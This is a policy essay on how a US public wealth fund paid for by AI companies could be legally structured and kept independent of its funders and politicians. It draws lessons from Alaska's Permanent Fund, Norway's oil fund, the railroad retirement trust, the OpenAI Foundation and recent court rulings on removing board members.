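The amendment gives the income much less protection than the principal. It sends all income to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Legislators have used that exception since 1982, and the income now goes into an earnings reserve. The corporation invests the reserve together with the principal, but the legislature can spend the reserve by a simple majority, subject to the governor's veto.

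In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividends, and a state senator and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature commit the earnings to dividends permanently, out of reach of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), holding that the 1976 amendment made an exception for revenue going into the fund, not for the use of its income. So a legislature can't protect the earnings from its successors by statute.

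At a March hearing of the Alaska Senate Finance Committee (2025), a senator asked what in the constitution would stop the legislature from spending the whole reserve in one session. Deven Mitchell, the corporation's executive director, said nothing would.

The barrier between the two accounts is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on an accounting rule that a gain becomes spendable income only when the corporation sells the asset. At the time of the hearing, the principal account held $71.4 billion, but only $58.6 billion was permanent deposits, and the rest was gains on unsold assets. When Senator Jesse Kiehl asked whether a new governor could have the entire portfolio sold and use $17 billion for anything, Mitchell said yes. The legislature would still have to appropriate the money, but the governor appoints the corporation's trustees, so one election could make most of the fund's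 accumulated gains available for appropriation.

The principal keeps none of the gains from assets the corporation has sold, so inflation erodes it unless the legislature moves money back from the reserve every year. A statute sets the amount, but no court makes legislators obey it. Rietveld (2024), in *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska*, found that legislators made no regular transfer in five fiscal years between 2016 and 2022, then made large catch-up transfers at irregular intervals.

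Legislators have not plundered the fund. Of the $114.5 billion it had earned by the end of 2025, $63.1 billion was still in it, including $8.3 billion that legislators had voluntarily added to the principal. But over the same years the state came to rely on the fund. In 2018 the legislature adopted a percent-of-market-value draw, which pays out a fixed share of a fund's value, usually averaged over several years. Alaska's rule allows up to 5 percent, and the draw now provides more than 66 percent of the state's general fund revenue.

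That may suit the companies that pay into the fund. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) argues that when the state keeps money meant for dividends, it spares high earners, non-residents and oil companies from taxes they would otherwise pay. Keithley is campaigning for a protected dividend, and any new source of revenue reduces the need for taxes somewhat. But the argument applies to an AI fund too. If Congress could spend the fund's earnings on ordinary programs, it would have less reason to raise taxes on AI companies, and the companies would benefit without having to lobby.

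### The proposals to merge Alaska's accounts

Alaska's arrangement can also fail by running out of spendable money while the principal is full. Rietveld found that the reserve would have covered the following year's payments almost 17 times over in 2017 but less than three times over in 2023. At the 2025 hearing, Mitchell cited a legislative budget analyst's model that put the chance of a failed transfer at 46 percent. If a transfer failed, the state would have to cut services and dividends immediately, with no time to raise taxes, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund Corp. board again warns*.

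The fund's trustees have called for a single account in four resolutions since 2000. Two versions came before the last legislature. One, described in the Alaska Senate Finance Committee's *Sectional Analysis Senate Joint Resolution 14*, would move the reserve into the principal, keep all future income in the fund, and limit withdrawals to 5 percent of the fund's average value over five years. Governor Mike Dunleavy's version, in the Alaska Legislature's *Senate Joint Resolution No. 23* (2026), has the same limit but would also send half of each withdrawal to residents as dividends, without requiring an appropriation.

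An amendment needs 14 of the 20 senators and 27 of the 40 representatives, and then a majority of voters. The governor can't veto it. Those numbers are within reach. In April 2026 the Senate voted 17 to 3 for a separate amendment creating an education fund, as Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Senate advances constitutional amendment to establish education fund* (2026) reported. A merger of the accounts once came within one vote of reaching the ballot, according to a former head of the corporation whom Johnston quotes. Larry Persily, a journalist who spoke at the same forum, said mergers keep failing because some legislators block any that leaves the dividend out of the constitution, while others block any that puts it in. In December 2026 Alaska still had two accounts, though the governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, had said he would push for an amendment.

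Another serious objection to the merger is that it could let the state spend principal that is now protected. At present, the draw has to shrink or stop if earnings fall short. In a merged fund, the state could keep taking its 5 percent, so Keithley thinks the merger protects government spending more than it protects the fund. The governor's version would allow this, because it exempts the yearly withdrawal from the ban on spending principal. The risk is real at 5 percent. Johnston reports figures from the fund's consultant, Callan, showing that a draw of that size would have exceeded the fund's earnings after inflation in 14 of the last 30 five-year periods.

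For an AI fund, the single account still looks like the better choice. AI companies pay small dividends or none, so a fund that could spend only its realized income would have almost nothing to spend until it sold shares. Whoever decided on sales would then also decide how much the legislature could spend. A spending cap based on the whole fund's value avoids this if it is low enough. New Mexico has a single account. In 2022 its voters raised the draw on the state's land grant fund from 5 to 6.25 percent, with a safeguard that automatically stops the increase if the fund falls below $17 billion.

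### Norway's account at the central bank

Omarova's *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* describes Norway's Government Pension Fund Global as a deposit account at Norges Bank, the central bank. The fund is not itself a legal entity. The Ministry of Finance formally owns the account, pays in the state's petroleum income, and sets the investment guidelines, while a division of the bank does the investing. The Storting, Norway's parliament, lays down the framework in the Government Pension Fund Act and must approve any significant change of investment strategy.

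This design gives oil companies no direct leverage over the fund. Like any other taxpayer, they pay the state, and the ministry then moves the money into the account. They can't attach conditions to taxes they owe, and they can't make a side agreement with the fund, because an account can't sign a contract. They also have no standing, meaning no legal right to bring a case, over how the state invests or spends the money they paid in tax. They have to seek influence through ordinary politics, for example by lobbying for lower taxes and looser drilling rules. Equinor, the largest, has closer ties to the state, because the government owns 67 percent of it and the fund receives the dividends.

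Norway's fund has weaker legal protection than Alaska's principal, because a simple majority of the Storting could amend the act. The limit on yearly spending, which ties withdrawals to the fund's expected return, is only a guideline outside the act, but governments have followed it since 2001. Part of the reason is that Norway kept its ordinary taxes, so the fund covers nearly 20 percent of government spending, whereas Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax and depends on its fund for most of its general revenue. However, a country with an oil surplus can more easily leave the money alone, and the United States runs a large deficit that copying Norway's statute would not change.

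### Which forms a US fund could use

The strongest form, a constitutional amendment, is practically out of reach at the federal level. It takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and nobody has proposed one for an AI fund. S. 4825 would create its fund by ordinary statute, which a later Congress could amend or repeal. Congress can let payments continue without a yearly vote, as it has for Social Security, but a later Congress could undo that too.

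A public corporation is a separate legal person, created by statute and owned by the government. It can hold shares in its own name, sign contracts, go to court and hire investment staff at market salaries. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Stewardship Through Strong Governance* describes the state's version as "quasi-independent". The governor appoints its trustees, the statute requires them to invest prudently, and state ethics and open-meetings laws apply to them. This separation protects daily investment decisions better than it protects the money. Alaska's legislature decides what happens to the earnings whatever the trustees think, and a president might claim the power to dismiss a federal corporation's directors.

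Norway's account can't sign contracts, but a fund that owns shares in a private AI company probably has to. Private companies usually make shareholders accept an agreement that limits whom they can sell to, what information they receive and sometimes how they vote. A donor could use such an agreement to regain some of the influence that an irrevocable transfer was supposed to end. A founding statute can prevent this by listing terms the fund may not accept, such as a company's right to approve a sale.

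Private trusts and charities are the hardest for a legislature to change. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a private college's charter, holding that the charter was a contract the state could not impair. The ruling rested on the Constitution's Contract Clause, which binds the states but not Congress. A private form does not protect the assets themselves, and Papua New Guinea's parliament canceled the Ok Tedi fund's shares. Congress can also create a trust outside the government and write its terms, as it did in 2001 for railroad workers' pensions. When a company sets up the trust, the company writes the terms.

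### Bodies that technology companies have created

Facebook, now Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about which posts to remove. Managers who disliked a ruling might have cut the board's budget, so that October the company created a Delaware trust and committed $130 million to it. The trust owns a small company that pays the board's members and staff. Facebook was the settlor, meaning it created the trust and wrote its terms, and the board's charter also lets Facebook appoint the trustees.

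The charter protects the board's rulings. Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how the member decided a case. The charter can change only if a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Meta all agree, so Meta can't weaken the board on its own, but it can block any reform that would strengthen the board.

The trust's funding is a bigger weakness. Facebook expected the first $130 million to last for about two three-year terms, and Meta promised another $150 million in 2022. The company can't take back what it has paid in, but it has no permanent duty to pay more. Once the trustees have spent the money, they can only close the board, so everyone who works there has reason to care whether Meta will give more. A trust that relied on annual donations would have this problem from the first day. Holding shares and spending only a modest percentage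 each year would avoid it.

The OpenAI Foundation is closer in size to a public wealth fund. It is the nonprofit that has controlled OpenAI since the business began, and it took its present name in October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the foundation's interests at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The charity therefore already holds about four times what the government would get from OpenAI's 5 percent offer.

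The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly 0.025 percent of what it held. US law makes private foundations distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, which would have been more than $8 billion, but OpenAI's nonprofit has counted as a public charity, which the rule does not cover. Comparing the two figures is a little harsh, because the foundation received the equity only in October, the shares have no public market, and it announced a $25 billion program for health and AI safety at the same time. Still, no payout rule requires it to spend that money by any date.

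The foundation's directors are another concern because nearly all of them also sat on the company's board when the restructuring closed, including Sam Altman, its chief executive. The foundation formally controls the company by appointing its directors, but in practice largely the same people decide whether the company should sell new shares to investors and whether the foundation should sell some of its own. A sale by the foundation could lower the price the company gets for its new shares.

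Before the restructuring, investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. The restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit ordinary shares and the share rights instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, reviewed the exchange and insisted on conditions. The exchange may have been fair, but the public, whom the charity exists to benefit, had no vote on it. Citizens would also have no vote on such an exchange in a public wealth fund unless the law gave them one.

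### What a settlor can keep, and how a deed can rule it out

A company that sets up a trust for the public can call it independent while keeping a good deal of control. Most US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute whose default rules cover whatever a trust's deed leaves out. Several of those rules favor the settlor, the party that creates the trust.

- Power to revoke or amend. Under the code a settlor can cancel or rewrite a trust unless the deed makes it irrevocable. The deed should say so, and should also deny the settlor any power to amend, since a company could otherwise keep the trust in existence and change its purpose.
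- Power over the trustees. A deed can let the settlor appoint and dismiss them. Even if it does not, the code allows a settlor to ask a court to remove a trustee. The deed should give appointments to someone else and make the company waive the right to go to court.
- Power to direct. Many modern deeds let the settlor, or a "trust protector" whom the settlor picks, veto payments or choose investments. A drafter has to look for these powers under several names, including "adviser" and "committee".
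- The right to whatever is left. If a charity's purpose fails, a court normally redirects the money to a similar purpose, but the code lets a deed return it to the settlor instead if the failure comes within 21 years. A company that could expect the shares back would gain from the fund's failure. The deed should name another public body to receive them.
- The right to enforce. The settlor of a charitable trust can sue the trustees for straying from its terms. That is a useful safeguard when the settlor is a dead philanthropist's family, but less so when it is a company that the trustees may want to annoy. A state attorney general should have this power instead.

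Even if a deed excludes all of these, the company may still have the power to stop giving, which only the terms of payment can remove.

A private trust that pays every citizen the same amount could also be struck down. Charitable trusts can last forever, but many courts do not consider equal payments regardless of need to be charity. In 1951 Virginia's highest court struck down a trust in a will that would have paid the young pupils of one school a share of its income each Easter and Christmas. The court called the gift benevolent but not charitable, and a trust that was not charitable could not last indefinitely. A trust for all Americans might fail in the same way, and its shares could then revert to the company. If Congress wants a trust to pay a universal dividend, it should pass a law declaring that the trust is valid and has no time limit.

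### Clauses for each form

Any founding document should deny contributors a seat, a vote, a veto and any right to the return of their shares, and should require the fund to refuse gifts that come with conditions. The other terms depend on how a funder could get around these.

If a state creates its fund in its constitution, the constitution should protect the fund's earnings as well as its deposits, and limit how much the state can withdraw from the total. Alaska's constitution sets the minimum share of the state's royalties that must go into its fund, but not what companies pay. For an AI fund, the constitution should also set these payments, so that companies can't lobby legislators to lower them session by session. Companies could still pay for a ballot campaign to amend the constitution, so the state would need to publish who finances such campaigns.

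The most useful clause for a statutory account is Norway's separation of payer and fund, under which companies pay the Treasury and only the Treasury pays the account. Congress can't make the law permanent, but it can make changes slow and visible, for example by requiring a recorded vote, a published estimate of what each company would gain, and a year's delay before any change takes effect. A later Congress could repeal those requirements too, but it would have to do so publicly.

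A public corporation needs limits on what its board can do. The Ok Tedi fund's directors could rewrite the rules on their appointment because the founders had not protected those rules from amendment. The statute should fix the rules on appointments and purpose, and let the board write only its investment policies. It should also void any shareholder agreement that limits the corporation's freedom to sell, to sue or to publish its contracts.

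A private trust needs the most drafting, since the funder's lawyers will usually write the first version. The deed should exclude the settlor's powers, forbid anyone to serve both the trust and a contributing company, and set a minimum yearly payout that the trustees can't suspend. It should also require public notice and then court approval before the trustees exchange the fund's shares for anything else the company offers.

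## Who runs the fund, and how they are kept independent

Even a well-drafted founding document leaves many decisions to the people who run the fund. A board could please a funder without breaking any rule, for instance by repeatedly putting off the sale of the funder's shares. A law on an AI fund must therefore also specify who can join the board, who can remove its members, and what ties members may have to the companies that fund it before, during and after their service.

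### Who chooses the board

The governor of Alaska appoints all six trustees of the corporation that invests the Permanent Fund. Two must be heads of state departments, one of them the revenue commissioner. The other four are members of the public with wide experience in finance, investment or business management. They may hold no other state or federal office, and they serve staggered four-year terms. Cole objects in a March 2026 column, *One person has far too much power over the Permanent Fund*, that nobody formally vets the candidates or votes to confirm them. A new governor also brings in new department heads, so a third of the board can change right after an election. Smith (2026) reports in *Alaska Gov.-elect Kreiss-Tomkins continues rollout of cabinet appointments* that Kreiss-Tomkins, the governor-elect, has already named Anthony Mallott as revenue commissioner.

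Representative Sarah Vance (2026), in *House Bill No. 315*, proposed having the legislature confirm the public trustees, giving them six-year terms, and requiring the governor to fill any vacancy within 30 days. FastDemocracy's *HB 315* (2026) lists one committee hearing, in April, and nothing after it. The bill also had a constitutional problem, because Alaska's constitution provides for legislators to confirm boards that run a principal department, regulate an industry or decide cases, and in 1976 the state supreme court stopped them from extending confirmation to other officials. Cole thinks the legislature might avoid this problem by making the corporation a principal department. The US Constitution has no such obstacle, since Senate confirmation is the normal way to appoint senior federal officials.

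Other funds divide the power to choose who runs them. In South Dakota, a board of legislators appoints five of the eight members of the council that invests about $21 billion of state money, according to the South Dakota Investment Council's *Investment Performance FY26 and Budget Request FY28* (2026). The directors of Canada's pension fund come through an independent selection process that favors professional expertise. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, recommends that process as a model for an AI fund. Ashby Monk, a Stanford researcher, wants the United States to "literally copy and paste" the Canadian, Australian or New Zealand arrangement. As Monk describes the idea in *US sovereign wealth fund could be a game-changer*, an article on the investment news site Top1000funds.com, politicians would make the appointments after a selection committee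 had weeded out unsuitable people.

| Fund | Who picks the board |
|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The governor picks all six trustees |
| South Dakota's state funds | Legislators pick five members; three officials serve automatically |
| Norway's oil fund | The government picks the board of the central bank, which picks the fund's chief executive |
| Canada's pension fund | The government, after independent screening |
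| US railroad retirement trust | Railroads pick three trustees, unions pick three, and those six pick the seventh |

A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for Comptroller General, the head of the government's audit office, and the president then nominates someone. A similar commission could screen candidates to run an AI fund, with a ban on nominations from the companies and a published shortlist. Congress probably can't force the president to choose from the list, but voters would see if the president ignored it.

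### What happens when politicians sit on investment boards

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) studied 2,662 investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians in their governance were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. They also bought into industries with higher price-earnings ratios, where investors paid more for each dollar of profit, and those ratios fell over the following year. Funds with outside managers bought into industries with lower ratios, which then rose.

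This is a correlation, and the ministers may not have caused the difference, since a government that puts them on the board may also have told the fund to support local industry. Still, investing in an expensive domestic industry is the mistake the people running an American AI fund would be most tempted to make. Alaska may have made a small version of it. While Craig Richards, a former state attorney general, led the board, it started an in-state investment program that had not delivered positive results by November 2025, according to the Juneau Empire's *Dunleavy makes new pick for Alaska Permanent Fund Corp. board of directors* (2025).

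*Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) examined the private equity investments of about 200 US public pension funds. The more seats state officials held on a fund's board, the worse these investments did, even though the officials had relatively good financial education and experience. Returns were also lower where the officials had received more campaign money from the finance industry. Boards dominated by elected employees also did worse, but by less, and inexperience seemed to explain the difference. Many boards owed their makeup to statutes passed decades earlier, so poor returns are unlikely to be the reason politicians were on them. Of the available studies, this one gives the best reason to keep officeholders off the board, and it suggests that they should be kept off even if they have finance qualifications.

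Clark and colleagues recently scored the independence of 14 US state funds and 29 large foreign ones, based on each fund's legal separation from government, the makeup of its board and how much investment authority the government had delegated to it. The two groups' averages did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that state funds are a fair guide to designing a federal one. With only 14 state funds, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Independence was correlated with good national governance but not with the fund's size. Copying Norway's rules may therefore not produce Norway's results, because good rules may partly be a product of good government.

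A board also needs to be free to make unpopular decisions. South Dakota's pension fund returned 10.6 percent in the year to June 2026, against 17.7 percent for its benchmark. The state's investment council had kept extra cash because it considered shares expensive, which cost about 4 percentage points, and weak private investments cost a little more. The council's judgment may turn out to be wrong, but an AI fund would sometimes have to hold back in the same way during a boom in its own funders' shares, and a board that faced voters every two years would find it very hard.

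### Whether the companies can have seats

Letting AI companies choose trustees for a fund they pay into has a close precedent in what Congress did for the railroads, even though it sounds indefensible. Railroads and their workers both pay payroll taxes toward a federal pension system, which until 2001 could hold its reserves only in government securities. The Railroad Retirement and Survivors' Improvement Act of 2001 created the National Railroad Retirement Investment Trust, which can invest in shares and other assets. The railroads choose three of its seven trustees for three-year terms, the unions choose three, and those six choose an independent trustee.

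The law requires trustees to have experience in financial management and pension plans, and to act only in the interest of the pension system and its members. They may not use the assets for their own benefit or represent anyone with an opposing interest. An outside accountant audits the trust every year. The Railroad Retirement Board, the federal agency that pays the pensions, can sue if the trustees break the rules.

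The trust has worked reasonably well. It received about $21 billion from the pension system, has since sent back more than that to pay pensions, and still holds more than $20 billion. Much of this was due to rising markets, since almost any diversified fund did well over those years. The trust's weakest safeguard has been auditing. For years the agency's inspector general declined to give an opinion on the agency's accounts because the inspector's staff could not get access to the trust's auditor.

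The railroads had good reasons to want the trust to succeed. A formula raises the payroll tax when reserves run low and lowers it when they are ample. Employers paid 16.1 percent of covered wages before the act, and in recent years they have paid 13.1 percent. A railroad trustee who steered money to a friend's investment firm would raise his own company's taxes. Congress sets the pensions, and the trust spreads its money over many markets, so its decisions have little effect on any railroad's share price.

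An AI fund that held its funders' shares would reverse these incentives. A trustee from OpenAI would have a direct interest in whether the fund sold OpenAI stock, and a trustee from Google might welcome the sale. Citizens also have no equivalent of the rail unions, which are experienced in bargaining with the companies and know when they are being cheated.

The railroad case therefore supports denying a company any seat, nomination or veto on a fund that holds its shares, but it does not support excluding payers in every case. If AI companies paid a cash tax into a broad portfolio, and the rate fell as the fund grew, a few industry trustees might do little harm. The fund would still have little reason to include them, because it could hire the same expertise.

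### Terms, dismissal and the firing of Angela Rodell

Alaska gives its public trustees some protection from the governor. Under the Alaska Legislature's *CSSB 379(FIN)*, the governor can remove them only for cause and must state the reason in writing. As soon as trustees receive the notice, they can no longer take part in the board's business, according to FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.070. Removal and vacancies* (2025). The corporation's chief executive, by contrast, serves at the trustees' pleasure.

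On December 9, 2021, the trustees of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation dismissed Angela Rodell, who had run it for about six years and had just overseen record returns. The vote was five to one, and both trustees who headed departments under the governor voted with the majority. The trustees gave Rodell no reasons and wrote in their press release only that they wanted new leadership. Rodell told legislators that the governor's office might have arranged the dismissal as political revenge. The legislature hired lawyers, who questioned all six trustees under oath. *Report of Investigation Regarding Termination of Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation Executive Director* (Trickey, Slottee and Scully, 2022) found no evidence that Governor Dunleavy had ordered the dismissal or knew of it in advance. When Richards, then the chair, mentioned concerns about Rodell's performance, the governor replied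 that the decision belonged to the trustees.

The evaluation that led to the dismissal was much harder to defend. The board's charter required trustees to measure the chief executive against the corporation's goals, its strategic plan and her written duties, but they used a staff survey instead. Lucinda Mahoney, the revenue commissioner, ran the survey and wrote the summary, which included nearly all the negative comments and only some of the positive ones. It also left out the comparison with the previous year, when Rodell's scores had been lower. Only four of the six trustees filled in the survey. Several trustees spoke of a lack of trust, but none could name a time when Rodell had misled them.

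Politics influenced Rodell's dismissal less directly than she suspected. In June 2021, with the governor and legislature deadlocked over the budget, Rodell issued a press release about the harm a government shutdown would do to the fund. Two trustees cited the release as a reason for dismissing her, though a similar one in 2017 had brought no complaint. That August, Rodell posted on Twitter how much of the fund's spendable reserve the governor's budget bill would use. The governor's staff complained to Mahoney, who passed the complaint on. Nobody had to order her dismissal, because some trustees already considered embarrassing the governor bad judgment. Trickey and colleagues concluded that the dismissal was lawful, since a board may dismiss an at-will executive it has lost confidence in.

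They also advised the trustees to follow their charter in future. Two years after the dismissal, the board voted unanimously to stop writing evaluations of its chief executive and to give feedback orally in private, according to The Alaska Current (2023). Trustee Gabrielle Rubenstein, who proposed the change, argued that published evaluations could hurt an executive's later career. That may be true, but without written evaluations, nobody outside the board could check the reasons for a future dismissal.

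The law should let an AI fund's board dismiss the chief executive, so that it can remove a poor or compromised manager. But the chief executive will eventually have to publish a number that embarrasses a president or a funder, so the board should have to hear the executive before voting, vote in public, and give written reasons tied to goals it had already published. Officials who also work for the president or governor should have no part in evaluating the chief executive.

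### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of protected federal boards

For 90 years Congress could protect a federal board by allowing the president to dismiss its members only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for most agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, because keeping them did not suit his priorities. The Court held by six votes to three that the president needs no cause to dismiss officials who exercise executive power, and it overruled the 1935 decision that had upheld the commission's independence.

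On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while she challenged her dismissal. The majority reasoned that the founders had kept the early national banks out of presidential control and that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition, according to *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented and asked how history could support "both a categorical rule and a carveout", Talking Points Memo reported.

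These rulings make an ordinary federal commission a weak way to keep an AI fund independent. Commissioners who voted the fund's shares to influence companies, or who enforced a tax on them, would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so a president could replace them at any time. A company that wanted a commissioner removed would have to persuade only the president.

A fund that only invested would have a better argument against letting the president remove its members. The Court accepted that some bodies Congress creates have no executive power, and gave the congressionally chartered Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. But the same opinion treated all members of the Sinking Fund Commission as people the president could remove. Congress created that commission in 1790 to buy back government debt, and it is about as close as the founders came to a federal investment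 fund.

Congress could instead copy Norway and put the fund in the central bank. But the Federal Reserve's protection from presidential dismissal rests on its role in monetary policy, and managing AI shares is not part of that role. The courts might protect the bank's governors and still let the president dismiss the fund's managers. Putting the fund there would also pull the Federal Reserve into arguments over AI companies, which its governors would reasonably resist.

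That leaves a body outside the government, like the railroad trust, which Congress declared not to be a federal agency, though a declaration alone isn't enough. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the passenger railroad, the Court held that a corporation the federal government sets up for its own purposes is part of the government under the Constitution if the government permanently appoints most of its directors. Most of an AI trust's trustees would therefore need to come from elsewhere. State treasurers are one possibility, though they are politicians too. The trust would also have to leave tax collection and enforcement to the Treasury. This looks like the most promising option, but no court has tested the design since *Slaughter*, so a drafter shouldn't assume it is safe.

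Congress can still make it somewhat harder for a president to dismiss members of a federal commission. It could require the president to give lawmakers written reasons 30 days before a dismissal, as the law does for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without that notice, so the requirement is worth having but won't stop a determined president. States have more freedom to protect the people who run their funds, because *Slaughter* concerns only the federal government. A state could adopt the test from *Cook*, under which "cause" means unfitness for the job and the official must see the evidence and get a chance to answer it.

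### Interests that board members and managers must give up

In April 2024 the Alaska Landmine's *Permanent Fund board member set up meetings* published leaked emails about Rubenstein, then the board's vice chair and head of the private equity firm Manna Tree. She had arranged meetings between the fund's staff and her business associates. One was between a fund analyst and her father, David Rubenstein, a co-founder of the investment firm Carlyle, which already managed about $800 million for the fund. Cole's *Dunleavy fails to appoint replacement for Rubenstein on Permanent Fund* (2024) reported that Marcus Frampton, the fund's chief investment officer, had warned colleagues in January 2024 about "dozens upon dozens of investment manager referrals" in 18 months. In one case, Cole's *Alaska Permanent Fund faces its most serious crisis* reported, Rubenstein had texted Frampton an emphatic pitch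 for TCW, a firm whose largest owner, Frampton wrote, was her father. The fund considered the idea and declined.

Rubenstein insisted that she had followed the rules. Her spokesman said that introducing managers was part of the job and that the fund had not invested with anyone she referred (Halftermeyer, 2024, *A CEO abruptly resigned from a board after leaked emails*). If so, the staff did their job and the fund lost nothing on these deals, but the staff had to repeatedly refuse someone who helped decide their chief executive's future. Rubenstein also chaired the committee that was supposed to write rules on contact between trustees and staff, according to the Wrangell Sentinel (2024).

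The board investigated both the allegations and the leak. Rubenstein resigned on July 24, 2024, which ended the board's investigation of her conduct, and her seat was still empty in November. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Elects Officers, Takes Steps to Strengthen Governance* (2024) reports that, at the meeting where she resigned, the trustees approved several governance changes and asked staff to keep working on others. The Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Permanent Fund trustee Ellie Rubenstein resigns after email leak* (2024) reports that her committee had proposed more openness about referrals. An AI fund could make this simpler. Its trustees should send every investment idea to staff in writing, through a published register, and an outsider should investigate complaints even after the accused trustee has left.

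Norway had a harder case, because the conflict of interest came from the new chief executive's own fortune. In March 2020 the central bank chose Nicolai Tangen to run the oil fund. Tangen had founded AKO Capital, a London hedge fund, and was one of Norway's richest people. His name had not been on the published list of applicants. Newspapers then reported that Yngve Slyngstad, the outgoing chief executive, had been a guest at a lavish seminar Tangen gave in Philadelphia in 2019 and had flown home on a plane Tangen paid for.

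Tangen first offered to keep a 43 percent stake in AKO without controlling it, and to have an independent manager look after the rest of his money. The bank's supervisory council, which parliament appoints, objected. The fund and AKO bought shares in some of the same markets, and AKO used funds registered in tax havens, which the oil fund was supposed to discourage. Arm's-length management could not solve this, because a blind trust works only if the owner doesn't know what is in it, and Tangen would have known that he still owned 43 percent of AKO.

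In August parliament's finance committee insisted that the bank remove the conflict. Tangen agreed to transfer his whole stake to a charitable foundation he had set up, sell his other fund investments and keep the money in bank deposits. He started work on September 1, 2020. The settlement shows that a fund can hire a very rich insider if the insider gives up enough. It also shows why a separate body should have the authority to object in public, since the bank's own board had accepted the weaker arrangement. Settling the terms before announcing the appointment would have been much easier.

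People with AI expertise will often own shares or options in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A law should require trustees, senior managers and their spouses to sell all direct holdings in any funder before they start, including options and stakes in venture funds that own AI startups. Two practical points need attention:

- Broad index funds should be exempt. Nvidia and Microsoft are so large that almost anyone with retirement savings owns some of each, and federal ethics rules already make an exception for diversified funds.
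- Selling can trigger a very large tax bill. Federal officials who have to sell can postpone the tax by moving the proceeds into diversified funds or government securities. Congress would have to extend this relief to trustees of a private trust, or many qualified people would decline.

Rules on spouses would not have covered the Rubenstein case. For parents, siblings and business partners, recusal (standing aside from a decision in which one has a personal interest) is more realistic than a forced sale, because nobody can make a trustee's father sell his company. Recusal has to cover informal contact with staff, including text messages, or the trustee could still influence the decision.

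### Moving between the fund and its funders

A fund manager who has sold their shares in AI companies but hopes to work for one next year still has a reason to treat it leniently, and a financial disclosure form would not reveal this.

Existing federal rules mostly limit what former officials may do, not where they may work. Senior officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. A stricter rule bars officials who made certain decisions on a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from that contractor for one year. New officials usually have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year.

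That stricter rule is the better model, because a fund's trustees could help a company far more through a single vote on selling its shares than by lobbying for it later. Two years seems reasonable for trustees and the chief executive, and one year for investment staff, who earn less and would be harder to recruit. The ban should cover consulting, paid speeches and board seats. At least trustees should also have to wait before joining the fund, since they don't need current inside knowledge of AI. For investment staff, a waiting period on entry might shut out too many good candidates, and Tangen's case suggests that full divestment can provide most of the same protection. The fund may have to pay people during the ban after they leave, as many hedge funds do.

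### Donations to the politicians who appoint the board

Funders could still influence a board through the officials who choose it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has dealt with the same problem among firms that manage money for public pension funds. Under the pay-to-play rule it adopted in 2010, an investment firm may not take fees from a government client for two years after the firm or certain of its staff donate to an official who can influence that client's choice of managers.

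The rule applies without proof of a bribe. It exempts only small donations, up to $350 per election to a candidate the donor can vote for and $150 to any other. A firm can't avoid it by passing the money through someone else, and hiring a person who made a forbidden donation can bring the ban on the firm. In 2024 Wayzata Investment Partners, a Minnesota firm, paid a $60,000 penalty over one $4,000 donation, although the state pension board had invested with it years earlier and the donor had got the money back. A clear rule is far easier to enforce than one that requires proving motives, even if the result here looks harsh. The pension study by Andonov and colleagues also gives some reason to think that finance industry donations do damage.

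An AI fund could not copy the penalty of lost fees, because its funders pay money in and earn no fees. Instead, a company whose executives donated above the limit to an official with a say over the fund's board could lose the right to new federal AI contracts for two years. Congress already forbids federal contractors to donate to federal candidates, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2015. Corporations can't give directly to federal candidates, so the new rule would need to cover executives, major shareholders and company political committees.

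It would still miss the largest sums, because the pay-to-play rule does not cover independent political spending, which the Supreme Court has protected since 2010. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump and can raise unlimited amounts as long as it does not give the money to candidates. But courts have mostly upheld disclosure rules, so a fund law could require every funder to report such spending by itself and its senior executives, and require the president to publish the totals with each board nomination.

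## Whether to keep or sell the companies' shares

The people who run an AI fund would have to sell their own AI shares before starting work, but the fund itself might own little besides AI shares. A company that pays its contribution in stock leaves the fund with one enormous holding, and the law has to specify whether the fund keeps or sells it.

### How donated shares differ from cash

If OpenAI paid $42.6 billion in cash, the fund could buy small stakes in several thousand companies within a few months. If OpenAI handed over 5 percent of its stock instead, the fund would start with everything in one company. Keeping that stock is financially the same as receiving the cash and spending all of it on OpenAI shares. American trust law generally requires trustees to diversify, so a trustee who spent the cash that way would be in serious legal trouble. A trustee who keeps donated stock takes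 the same risk, but fewer people will question it because it doesn't look like a decision.

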